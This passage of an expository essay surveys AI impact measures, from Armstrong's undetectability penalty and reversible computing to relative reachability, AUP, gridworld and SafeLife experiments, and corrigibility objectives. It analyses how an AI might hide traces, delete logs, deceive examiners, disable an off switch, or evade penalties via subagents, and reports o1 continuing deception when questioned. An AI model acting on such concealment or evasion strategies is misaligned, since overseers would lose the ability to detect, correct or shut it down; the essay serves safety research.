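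The altered state therefore has a past in which nobody cracked the egg. In the normal direction of time, a puddle of rotten slime forms in the pan, then gradually becomes fresher and warms up until at 8:05 it looks just like a recently cooked egg. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's tape form in similarly freakish ways, and both are false. Yet this world breaks the laws only once, when a few molecules shift at 8:05, and after that it matches ours perfectly. So a set of traces, even together with the laws, doesn't guarantee that the event took place.

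This is a problem for Lewis's theory, but it helps an AI very little. An AI that moves a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 doesn't uncrack the egg, because the egg's past has already happened. It would have to steer the world forwards into one of the rare states in which all the evidence later vanishes. Elga explains that states with such abnormal futures are a tiny fraction of the states that look the same to us, and that they are scattered in specks and thin strands. Almost any disturbance would push the world out of them. Armstrong's examiner also doesn't need the certainty that Lewis claimed, because a likelihood ratio only compares probabilities. The probability that every trace of a takeover would disappear by chance is close to zero.

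An ordinary cover-up is much easier than reversing the motion of every molecule. Gretta could wash the pan, put the shell in a neighbour's bin and wipe the tape. That would fool a casual visitor, but the egg missing from the box and the blank stretch of tape might give her away to a detective.

### A computer that undoes its own work

A machine has much more control over its own memory than over the rest of the world. In *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer (1985) explain that information is lost when two previously distinct situations become indistinguishable. Their example is a rubber ball dropped from either one metre or two. Without friction, the ball would bounce forever, and the height of its bounce would always show where it had started. Friction brings it to rest, and then nobody looking at it can tell which height it fell from. The ball's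 energy has turned into heat, the random motion of molecules in the ball, the floor and the air.

Erasing a computer's memory has the same effect. According to Landauer's principle, which dates from 1961, erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), a set of notes, calls the result "somewhat disputed", although *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) lists an experimental verification that Bérut and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2012. If the AI in Armstrong's private room had a memory of 10¹⁸ bits (a figure invented for illustration), overwriting it would have to release only about 0.003 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple three millimetres. Real computers release far more, but in both cases the heat carries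 off the lost information in a form that no examiner with slightly noisy data could read.

Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer doesn't have to erase anything. Ordinary computers lose information at almost every step. An AND gate, for example, takes two inputs and gives a 1 only if both are 1. When it gives a 0, you can't tell which of the other three combinations went in. A reversible gate has enough outputs for you to work out its inputs. The extra outputs pile up as "garbage bits", and erasing them would use all the energy the design was supposed to save. Bennett's solution is to copy the answer and then run the computation backwards, which turns the garbage back into the original input. The machine ends up as it was before it started, and it can release as little heat as you like if it runs slowly enough.

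So in principle an AI could think for an hour, keep its answer and leave no sign in its memory that it had thought at all. In practice, small errors make this difficult. In a computer described by Bennett and Landauer, which calculates with colliding billiard balls, the random motion of molecules would ruin the results after a few dozen collisions. A device could put stray balls back on course, but only by discarding information about how they had strayed, which releases heat again. Other reversible designs tolerate this motion better. But none of them can undo an effect that has left the machine, such as a photon that has gone out of the window, because running a computation backwards requires every bit it produced.

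Reversible computing also allows a harm that no test of traces could detect. The commenter on Armstrong's post noted in passing that the AI "can simulate humans without restriction". If simulated people can suffer, an AI could make any number of them suffer terribly inside its own memory, then undo the computation and get the same penalty as an AI that had done nothing.

### Which course scores better?

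It seems very unlikely, then, that an AI could perfectly conceal a large effect on the outside world. But an AI with Armstrong's objective picks the plan with the highest score, and an imperfect cover-up may still score higher than staying in the room.

Armstrong's formula takes the task score, which runs from 0 to 1, and subtracts λ times the average likelihood ratio. Let λ be 0.1. An AI that stays in its room scores 0.99 on the task and leaves no trace. If it secretly takes control of the world's factories, it can score a full 1, and it cleans up so well that there is only a 1% chance of a single mark surviving. That mark would appear without the AI with a probability of one in a million. All these figures are invented, but they show how much the examiner matters:

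| Plan | Examiner | Task score | Average ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the room | either | 0.99 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Take over and clean up | P, who reads everything | 1 | about 101 | about −9.1 |
| Take over and clean up | people, who would find such a mark one time in 10,000 | 1 | about 1.01 | about 0.899 |

The takeover is a very bad plan against P, because one surviving mark would be such strong evidence. The AI would have to reduce the chance of leaving a mark from 1% to about 0.03% before the takeover became the better choice. Against the human examiners, the takeover scores slightly higher than restraint even with a 1% chance of a mark.

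The human examiners in the table are also passive, which favors the scheme because an AI could deceive real examiners. The AI can't reach P, but another commenter pointed out that it could leave a much later AI a message too subtle for even P to detect. Armstrong answered that this requires the later AI to be dangerous, which would be very bad news anyway.

P is only hypothetical, however, so a developer training a real system to behave this way would have to rely on checks that people and existing software can carry out. If the developer rewards the system whenever those checks find no side effects, the system will earn the reward both when it has none and when the checks miss the ones it has. More thorough checks make side effects harder to hide, but the developer is still rewarding the system whenever the checks find none.

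An AI has the strongest reason to hide its traces after something has gone wrong. Before it breaks a vase, it can avoid the penalty by walking around it. Once the vase is in pieces, the AI can lower its penalty only by repairing the damage or concealing it. An AI that answers to an ideal examiner has to repair the vase so well that nothing shows, but one that answers to people may find it much easier to sweep the pieces under a cabinet and delete the video.

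Even an AI that has done exactly what it was asked may have a reason to hide its work, because the penalty also applies to people's reactions unless the designers exempt them. The car-painting AI on Arbital, for example, might obscure people's vision so that they can't see the new colour.

Much weaker systems have already concealed what they did. OpenAI reported in its December 2024 system card for o1 that when the model had acted deceptively in a test and testers then questioned it, it very often kept deceiving them.

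### Undetectability against oversight

People oversee a machine by looking at its records, watching it work and asking it questions, all of which produce evidence that it ran. An AI penalized for being detectable therefore has an incentive to leave no logs. It could also be penalized more for truthfully saying that it did something last night than for most accidents, because such an explicit answer is about as strong as evidence gets.

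Armstrong would avoid this by exempting certain evidence from the penalty. In *Reduced impact AI* he considers adding a camera feed of the AI to the output channel if filming it ever proved safe, though he did not think it was. With good enough models of physics, the designers could even exempt what a human observer sees by adding that person's optic nerve to the channel. The penalty would then depend on whether the future holds any evidence beyond what the camera or the observer had already recorded. The AI would no longer have a reason to smash the camera, since the footage would not increase its penalty.

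An exempt camera also gives the AI an unpenalized way to influence whoever watches the film. Armstrong says that the AI "would not be supposed to output anything through that", but he doesn't explain how to stop it. The exemption also covers only what the camera records, so the AI has as much reason as before to hide anything it does out of view.

A suggestion on Arbital avoids the conflict by using the impact measure for a different purpose. The AI would list a plan's effects in order of size and report the large ones to its operators, who would decide which were acceptable. The measure would have to catch every large effect, but it wouldn't have to distinguish welcome effects from unwelcome ones. This seems a better use for an imperfect measure, because exaggerating an effect would waste some of the operators' time, whereas under a penalty the AI might try to suppress that effect.

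A designer can also keep the penalty and add a separate duty to tell the truth. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi gives the AI five objectives in order of priority: defer to humans, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do the task. Each has its own score and weight, and he chooses the weights so that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a failure on a higher one.

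The score for truthfulness is +1 if everything the AI says is true, given the state of the world and what it has observed, and −1 otherwise. Truthfulness has the weight α₃, so one lie lowers the total score by 2α₃. The lie can add at most α₄, the weight of low impact, plus 2Bα₅, because the task score runs from −B to B and has the weight α₅. Lying therefore never raises the total if 2α₃ is greater than α₄ + 2Bα₅, which is Nayebi's condition multiplied by two. With weights of 6, 5 and 1, and with B equal to 1, a lie loses 12 points and gains at most 7, so an AI with these priorities wouldn't lie about a broken vase to make its impact look smaller.

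Nayebi also uses a form of attainable utility preservation (AUP) to measure impact, which penalises changes in the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The penalty depends on what the AI believes about the world, not on what an examiner might find, so deleting a log doesn't reduce it. This removes the direct reward for concealment that an undetectability penalty creates.

His truthfulness score still has a large gap, because it applies only to what the AI says. An AI that sends an empty message gets the same +1 as one that gives a full account of itself, and so does one that says only true things but leaves out the important one. The top priority, deference, makes up for some of this. The AI has to propose each action and wait for a person to approve it, so it couldn't delete its records on its own. But the person has only their own observations and the AI's messages, and may not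 realise what they are approving. To close the gap, designers would have to score the AI for volunteering what its overseers need to know, which is much harder to define than a false sentence.

Nayebi proves that his AI behaves as intended in a single round of a simple game in which the AI proposes an action and a person can switch it off. A real system would have to learn its five scores from data and would get them slightly wrong. He proves that, with these errors, the chance of a failure in one round (acting without approval, lying or having a measurable impact) is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

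The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It uses a discount factor γ, the share of its value that a reward keeps if it arrives one round later, and requires the safety margin for each of three objectives to be greater than 2Bₘₐₓγ/(1 − γ). Here Bₘₐₓ is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, and Bₘₐₓ is always more than 4α₄, since three of the other weights are larger than α₄. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, so the theorem covers only an AI that values a reward in the next round less than a ninth as much as the same reward in this one. Even then, the upper bound on the chance of failure grows with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1, it is about 1.1 billion times higher for ten rounds than for one, so the guarantee is useless unless the errors are almost zero.

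It is also hard to measure whether an AI is telling the truth about itself. Nayebi suggests checking its statements against retrieved documents, in the style of TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. He says such checks work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but AI agents working for hours with tools would need richer data. An overseer can use a reference work to check what an AI says about the boiling point of water, but needs a record that the AI could not alter to check whether it deleted a file an hour ago.

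## How can irreversible change be measured and penalised?

If a penalty depends on what the AI can still do in the world, the AI can't lower it by hiding the pieces of a broken vase. Machine-learning researchers developed several penalties of this kind between 2018 and 2020 and tested them on simulated robots.

A designer has to choose a baseline and a rule for scoring how far the actual world has moved away from it. Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind separated these two choices in 2018. A bad choice of either can give the AI a reason to do something nobody wanted.

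### Three baselines and their faults

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the AI started. It works well when nothing but the AI changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the robot's moves, and a hungry customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The robot only has to cross the room. But an eaten dish is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the robot can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. Researchers call this fault interference. In the real world, an AI with the same baseline would have a reason to stop people from felling trees, moving house or growing old.

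Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the world in which the AI never ran, removes this incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it causes problems when the task is to change something. In another simulation, a vase travels towards the end of a belt, where it will break, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the robot is penalised for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting. Offsetting could be disastrous in medicine, because an AI that had cured cancer could bring the world closer to its baseline by making sure that as many people died each year as before.

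*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids offsetting by moving the baseline forward at every step. The AI compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything it has already done. It is penalised once for lifting the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safely on the floor, so putting it back on the belt would bring a second penalty.

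This stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects on its own. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the robot did nothing. The designers therefore have the AI compare two predictions, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing for a while, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first prediction, so the AI receives the penalty for the breakage when it lets go.

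A harder problem is that doing nothing is sometimes disastrous. A driver who stops steering on a winding road will crash. If the AI's penalty is measured against that crash, it can spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Designers could replace "do nothing" with "keep following the road", but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a default is hard to define without tailoring it to the task.

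Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found another fault. In their example, a robot has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The robot is penalised for the expected breakage when it opens the door, by the same amount whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase would break if it did nothing, so it gains nothing by closing the door. They recommended going back to the never-acted baseline, in which the door stayed shut and the vase is whole.

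That also brings back the incentive to offset. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both return the world to what it would have been without the robot. People approve of closing the door but not of putting the vase back, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while letting in the wind was an accident. A baseline doesn't contain that information. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise, in which the AI plans over a limited period and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. It would then have a reason to tidy up after itself, but not to reverse changes from years ago that people have since planned around.

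### Scoring the difference

The most direct rule asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let reach(x, y) stand for how easily the AI can get from state x to state y. It is the average of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the best route and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reach of 0.729, and a state that the AI can never get to has a reach of 0. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and reach is just the probability of ever arriving. With s for the actual state and b for the baseline state, the unreachability penalty is

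R = 1 − reach(s, b)

Relative reachability compares the two states as starting points for going anywhere else:

R = (1/N) Σ max(0, reach(b, y) − reach(s, y))

The sum, taken over all N possible states y, measures how much harder each state has become to reach. States that have become easier to reach contribute nothing.

Suppose a room contains two vases and a door that opens and closes freely. Each vase is whole or broken and the door is open or closed, which makes eight possible states. In the baseline both vases are whole, so all eight are within reach. Ignoring delay, the scores are:

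| What the robot does | States still within reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks one vase | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Breaks both vases | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

Unreachability gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so once the robot has broken one vase, breaking the other adds no further penalty. Under relative reachability, breaking the second vase still adds to the penalty.

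However, the penalty grows by less with each broken object. Every break halves the number of states within reach, so in a room with 100 vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 and breaking all 100 brings the total to just under 1. This matters when the task itself requires irreversible acts. If a robot has to break three eggs for an omelette, the eggs alone bring the penalty to 14/16, and smashing a vase as well adds only 1/16. If the recipe needs twenty eggs, the vase adds about one two-millionth. A penalty weight low enough to allow the twenty-egg omelette would then give the vase almost no protection.

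Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the measure from *Conservative Agency*, replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals. The AI doesn't pursue these goals, but it estimates how well it could. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score it could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

R(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

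The AI maximises its task reward minus λR, where λ plays the same role as μ in U = u − μR. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking a factory's machinery makes many goals harder to achieve. One of them is probably the goal the designers would have given the AI if they had thought of everything. An AI that protects its ability to pursue many goals may therefore protect that one too, even though nobody has written it down.

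Dividing the penalty by the total of what the AI could achieve anyway also helps in the omelette example. If there is one auxiliary goal for each state and delay doesn't matter, each broken object halves the AI's remaining ability and adds a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the vase is then penalised as much as breaking an egg, however many eggs the robot has already broken.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the AI from disabling its off switch. If people are about to switch the AI off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain in ability. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise this. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on gains also makes it harder for the AI to bring about changes that people want.

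Their 2020 method starts from the reason people care about side effects at all, which is that somebody may want to use the vase later. The AI does its present task and earns a bonus for how quickly it could then carry out another one, chosen at random. With nothing more, the bonus would make the robot grab the sushi, in case the next task involved sushi. So Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second robot that starts from the baseline state, and they pay the bonus only when both robots have reached the goal. In a world without chance, the bonus is

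β D Σ F(i) γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′)

F(i) is the probability of task i, nᵢ is the number of steps the AI would need, and nᵢ′ is the number the imaginary robot would need. The factor β sets the weight of the future, and D is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ before that. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the imaginary robot needs three steps for some task. If the AI needs five, that task contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the AI needs three, the task contributes 0.729, and it contributes the same if the AI needs only one, because the AI has to wait for the imaginary robot. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline world, the imaginary robot can never complete a task that involves the sushi, so the AI gains nothing by saving it.

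In worlds without chance, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline, and the 2020 paper proves that the bonus gives the AI no reason to interfere. The proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance.

### The gridworld experiments

The first tests used gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms divided into squares. A later version of the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues added AUP to the comparison. They trained a robot by trial and error over 10,000 attempts and repeated this 20 times for each penalty. They scored the results from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the ideal, but did not use this score in training.

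In the sushi restaurant, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and AUP both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the robot took the customer's food, and close to 1 with either of the other baselines. In the room with the vase on the belt, a robot with no penalty scored 0.98. Relative reachability with the never-acted baseline scored 0 if it discounted delay, because the robot put the vase back. The robot did not do this when the penalty ignored delay and counted only losses, because a robot holding a whole vase can still break it later and so has lost no options.

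The third room had a box in the way. On the shortest path, the robot would push the box into a corner and never get it out. On a slightly longer one, it would push it to the side, where it could still move it. Either way, the robot would end up on the far side of the box, unable to restore the original arrangement. Unreachability therefore penalised both paths equally and scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1.

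Only the box room tested whether a penalty prevents damage. A robot without a penalty already did well in the sushi and vase rooms, so those tested whether adding one creates new problems. The researchers chose each penalty's weight by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. Developers of a real system would have no such score, because if they could measure every bad side effect, they could penalise those effects directly.

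Turner and colleagues used five rooms in 2019. The robot had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person who was pacing up and down, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. The experimenters changed one feature of AUP at a time to see which features mattered:

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
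|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, without looking ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

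In these tests, relative reachability used a baseline in which the agent had never acted, and it penalised only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains too, so the table is weak evidence on whether it is better to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals than its ability to reach states.

The version that didn't look ahead failed the off-switch test because its designers had given it two steps in which to disable the switch. At the first step, it compared disabling the switch immediately with waiting one step and then disabling it, and found hardly any difference. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, for one point per step, with γ at 0.996 as in the experiment. The penalty for disabling the switch is then 1, although disabling it is worth 250 points more than being shut down.

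Each auxiliary goal assigned random scores to the states of the room, and none described a side effect. The experimenters normally used 30 goals but found that five were enough, which suggests that damage tends to spoil many goals at once. The weight λ mattered more. Reaching the target square ended the run and reduced the robot's score on every auxiliary goal to zero, so the penalty for finishing was exactly λ. At the standard λ of 0.67, the robot still gained 0.33 points by finishing a task worth 1 point, but at any λ above 1 it never finished.

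These methods quickly become hard to compute. In the 2020 tests of future tasks, the exact calculation ran out of memory in the largest room, which had three boxes and three coins. A small neural network could estimate the bonus there, but the robot still caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 without the bonus. In the sushi restaurant, adding the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per run. The tests didn't include the rescued vase on the belt. The method would probably have trouble there, because discounted relative reachability failed on that task with the same baseline.

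### A larger and more chaotic world

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much harder test. SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A small disturbance can spread into a large change, and the game has billions of possible states, while the earlier rooms had dozens. Wainwright and Eckersley thought AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could use them in such a large and changing world.

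*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife. The robot earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The designers wanted it to leave green cells alone, but changing them didn't affect its reward. The side-effect score measured how much the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the robot. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

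Random scores for billions of states would have been impossible to learn, so the robot first wandered about at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal. The robot spent a million steps learning how to raise it and another 3.9 million learning its task, with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison was with the same learning method, PPO, without a penalty:

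| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones keep appearing | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, but the robot earned less reward. In those tasks nothing changed unless the robot changed it. In the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing, the robot trained with the cruder penalty usually wandered about without earning any reward.

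AUP has an advantage partly because it only lightly penalises changes the robot can easily undo. The paper proves that if an AI can get from one state to another and back within k steps each way, the move can't change the value of any goal, scored from 0 to 1 at each step, by more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). SafeLife used a γ of 0.97, so moving a crate that the robot can put back in five steps changes the value of a goal by at most 4.7, while an irreversible move could change it by as much as 33.3.

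These are good results for a method that had no information about green cells. But the robot still caused between a quarter and three quarters of the usual damage, and Turner and colleagues measured this on the same levels it had trained on. They couldn't fully explain why a single goal worked so well, or why four or eight worked worse in SafeLife when more goals had helped in the small rooms. With λ at 0.5 the robot became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

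### Work since 2020

Later researchers have changed what the formula compares. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues to penalise, at each step, the change in the distance from the baseline. If dₜ is the distance at step t and γ is the discount factor, the penalty is γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ. When the AI adds up the discounted penalties over a whole task, everything cancels except the distance at the end. A cook could therefore cover the kitchen in flour as long as it cleaned up before it finished. That is sensible in a kitchen, but the same rule would let an AI seize the world and put everything back later, which Armstrong had tried to prevent.

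AUP as Turner and colleagues defined it assumes that the AI knows the state of the world. Nayebi's 2025 version drops this assumption by using the AI's beliefs. If b is what the AI believes before it acts and b′ is what it believes afterwards, the penalty for k auxiliary scores uᵢ is

R = (1/k) Σ |E_b(uᵢ) − E_b′(uᵢ)|

where E_b is an average over the states that the AI considers possible under b. Suppose the only score is 1 if a box contains a whole vase and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that gives this a probability of 50% and then crushes the box pays 0.5. An AI that wrongly feels sure that the box is empty pays nothing, so the protection depends on the AI having looked. The belief b′ also takes account of a person's reply, which means that an AI can pay a penalty for learning something when nothing in the world has changed.

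Nayebi's baseline is an imaginary action that leaves the world unchanged. This causes little trouble in his one-round game, because the AI can only act, wait for permission or shut down. But in a world that changes by itself, using the present state as the baseline would bring back the sushi problem.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies a penalty of the same form as AUP's to AI agents, but it uses scores from separate overseers in place of the AI's own abilities and adjusts λ as mistakes are discovered.

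### Whose options does the penalty protect?

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the AI can do. In the room with two vases, a robot that locks the door and keeps the only key gets a score of 0 because it can still open the door, even though the change is irreversible for everyone else. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out more generally that AUP and future tasks protect the AI's own options. It proposes starting with a limit on harm to the people in the AI's care and considering other objectives only within that limit.

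This gap widens as the AI becomes more powerful. Naiff and Goel observe that a powerful enough AI can do enormous things and still be able to achieve every goal it could before. An AI that could rebuild any city within a week could destroy one and be penalised only for the week's delay. If it could also reconstruct people from a record of their brains, even killing them might count as a temporary change.

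AUP is meant to prevent this by penalising gains in power, but Armstrong showed in 2020 that an AI can avoid the penalty by building a subagent, a second system that its own penalty doesn't cover. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to move rocks, and the AI can move ten tonnes a day. If it builds a digger that obeys its orders and can move a thousand tonnes a day, its own ability rises a hundredfold and the penalty is large. If it builds a digger that takes no orders but is designed to pursue the AI's goal, its own ability stays at ten tonnes, so the penalty is almost zero even though the digger does the work. An AI might get the same result by persuading a person to act for it.

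Naiff and Goel explain that the loophole works only against a penalty on gains. A penalty on losses still applies, because the AI would lose options if the subagent wrecked the world. Relative reachability therefore resists subagents, though it lets the AI gather power directly. AUP penalises the AI for gathering power directly but lets it build a powerful subagent. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of billions of facts about the world avoids the subagent problem, because a change counts no matter what causes it.

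### Do human values come back in?

Somebody has to decide what a measure counts, because if it counts only displaced mass, a slight shift in the planets' orbits outweighs the death of every human being. Relative reachability doesn't count mass, but it treats all states as equally important, which causes a similar problem. If the room with the vases also contains a grain of dust, which the robot can blow out of the window for good, there are sixteen possible states. Losing the grain puts eight of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5, the same as for losing a vase. Whether the shifted planets outweigh humanity would depend on how finely the designers had divided the possible orbits and the possible lives into states.

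Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback. Vases would then count for more than dust, but the method would depend on human values, which it was meant to do without.

AUP protected the vase using random goals, without anyone telling it that vases matter. This is limited evidence against the objection, because the experimenters had chosen what the rooms contained. Each room held little more than a crate, a person, a switch or a vase, so almost any goal would involve the thing that mattered. In a real kitchen, random goals might mostly concern details that don't matter, such as the positions of crumbs. The SafeLife result is stronger evidence because the compressed view of the game came from the AI's own exploration, but the green patterns were still a prominent part of a fairly simple picture.

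Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on what people care about, but argue that it is easier to learn than human values as a whole. An AI restricted to small impacts needs to measure only those accurately. For anything larger, it just has to recognise that the impact is too large. If it overestimates an impact, it loses some usefulness but does no harm. It can also rely on rough signs. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but any plan that removes the moon is certain to affect things they do care about. Finally, people agree more about what is important than about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a momentous act. Naiff and Goel therefore propose treating an act's impact as large if anyone would consider it large.

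The first two arguments seem sound, provided the AI does err on the side of caution. The last one has a drawback, because with eight billion people to consult, somebody will object to almost anything. Designers would have to decide whose objections count, which is also a question about values.

Naiff and Goel are more pessimistic about the research programme itself. They report the complaint that it has stalled over definitions that each turned out to be flawed, and they think AUP confuses how much an act changes with how useful the change is. They suggest asking people to rate the impact of many acts and training a separate model on the ratings, but warn that an AI might learn to exploit that model's mistakes. The researchers who built the measures claimed less than their critics sometimes assume. Krakovna and colleagues said that a safe and useful AI must, at a bare minimum, avoid interference,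 offsetting and indifference to the size of the damage. Turner and colleagues warned developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

Even with a perfect measure of irreversible change, designers would have to choose how heavily to penalise it. They could start with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI completes its task, as Turner and colleagues recommended in 2019. Naiff and Goel point out that this is safe only if the AI becomes useful before it becomes harmful, and if the designers can tell when they have lowered the penalty too far. They would notice at once if a robot pushed a crate into a corner, but if an AI's plan does its damage over thirty years, they may keep lowering the penalty because nothing seems wrong.

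## Can a machine with almost no impact still do useful work?

There may be no penalty setting that makes an AI both useful and safe, because people's reactions to anything it visibly does would change the world. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people would report and comment on the event, and that it could affect economic policy, philosophy and future AI development. Because the AI could foresee much of this, even one correct answer would count as a large impact under a strict penalty, and the AI would do best to stay silent.

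A machine with almost no impact could still do some work. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong imagines a constant stream of paperclips passing through the AI's room, with nobody keeping a careful count. The AI could add a few clips, and 50 years later nobody could tell. But making a few paperclips doesn't require a superintelligence. People would want one to cure a disease or turn away a comet, and everyone would notice the result.

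### Why there may be no safe setting

The formula U = u − μR shows how publicity could remove the safe range. Suppose R is the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any single fact on its designers' list, so that R can't exceed 1. With invented figures, the AI has three plans:

| Plan | Task score u | R if nobody hears of the AI | R if the news gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
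| Modest plan | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If nobody hears of the AI, the modest plan scores best at any μ between about 0.11 and 18, and designers who start with a high μ and lower it should find that plan. If people do hear of the AI, the modest plan beats doing nothing only when μ is below about 0.95, but the takeover beats doing nothing as soon as μ is below 1. The AI therefore goes straight from doing nothing to taking over as the designers lower μ past 1, and no value of μ makes it choose the modest plan.

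Even if a safe range exists, the designers don't know where it is or how wide. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine them taking a million steps through the settings at which the AI does nothing, then crossing the whole safe range in the next step. Smaller steps reduce this risk but take longer. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* lists the extra training time among the drawbacks that might tempt developers to cut corners.

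A fixed ceiling on R would work better in this example. If the designers ruled out every plan with an R above 0.97, the AI would choose the modest plan even with the publicity. But they would have to place the ceiling between 0.95 and 1 without knowing either figure, and the AI would have a reason to look for a takeover with an R of 0.96. Naiff and Goel suggest borrowing from the economics of risk and return by limiting the AI to plans that no other plan beats on both value and impact. All three plans in the table, including the takeover, pass that test, so somebody would still have to choose between them.

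### Exempting the answer

Designers usually know much more about the effect they want than about all the harms they fear. Armstrong's first way round the problem is therefore to exempt the wanted effect. In his example of the comet and the moon laser, the AI sends the coordinates along an exempt output channel. The likelihood ratio in the penalty becomes

P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,Õ,B)

As before, S is the data from the future slice, X is the event that starts the AI, and B is the background information. O is the message. If the ratio is close to 1, an examiner who already knew the message would learn almost nothing more from the slice about whether the AI had run. The same coordinates reach the laser in both histories, so saving the Earth adds nothing to the penalty.

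The lower half of the ratio describes a history in which the AI never started but the message went out anyway. If that were impossible, the comparison would be undefined. Armstrong therefore connects the output wire to a container of noisy gas, whose random fluctuations produce a message if the AI fails to start. If the coordinates take up 40 bits, the gas has about one chance in a trillion of producing the right ones. The comparison still works because it takes the message as given, however unlikely it was.

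Daniel Dewey, another researcher, found a flaw in the first version of this idea. If you saw the correct coordinates and knew that X had failed, you would suspect that something else, such as a cosmic ray, had started the AI. Even if the chance of that were one in a billion, it would be about a thousand times more likely than the gas typing the coordinates by chance. The history "without" the AI would then almost certainly contain it, and the two histories could look alike however badly the AI behaved. Armstrong therefore replaced O in the lower half with Õ, the same message typed by the gas and nothing else.

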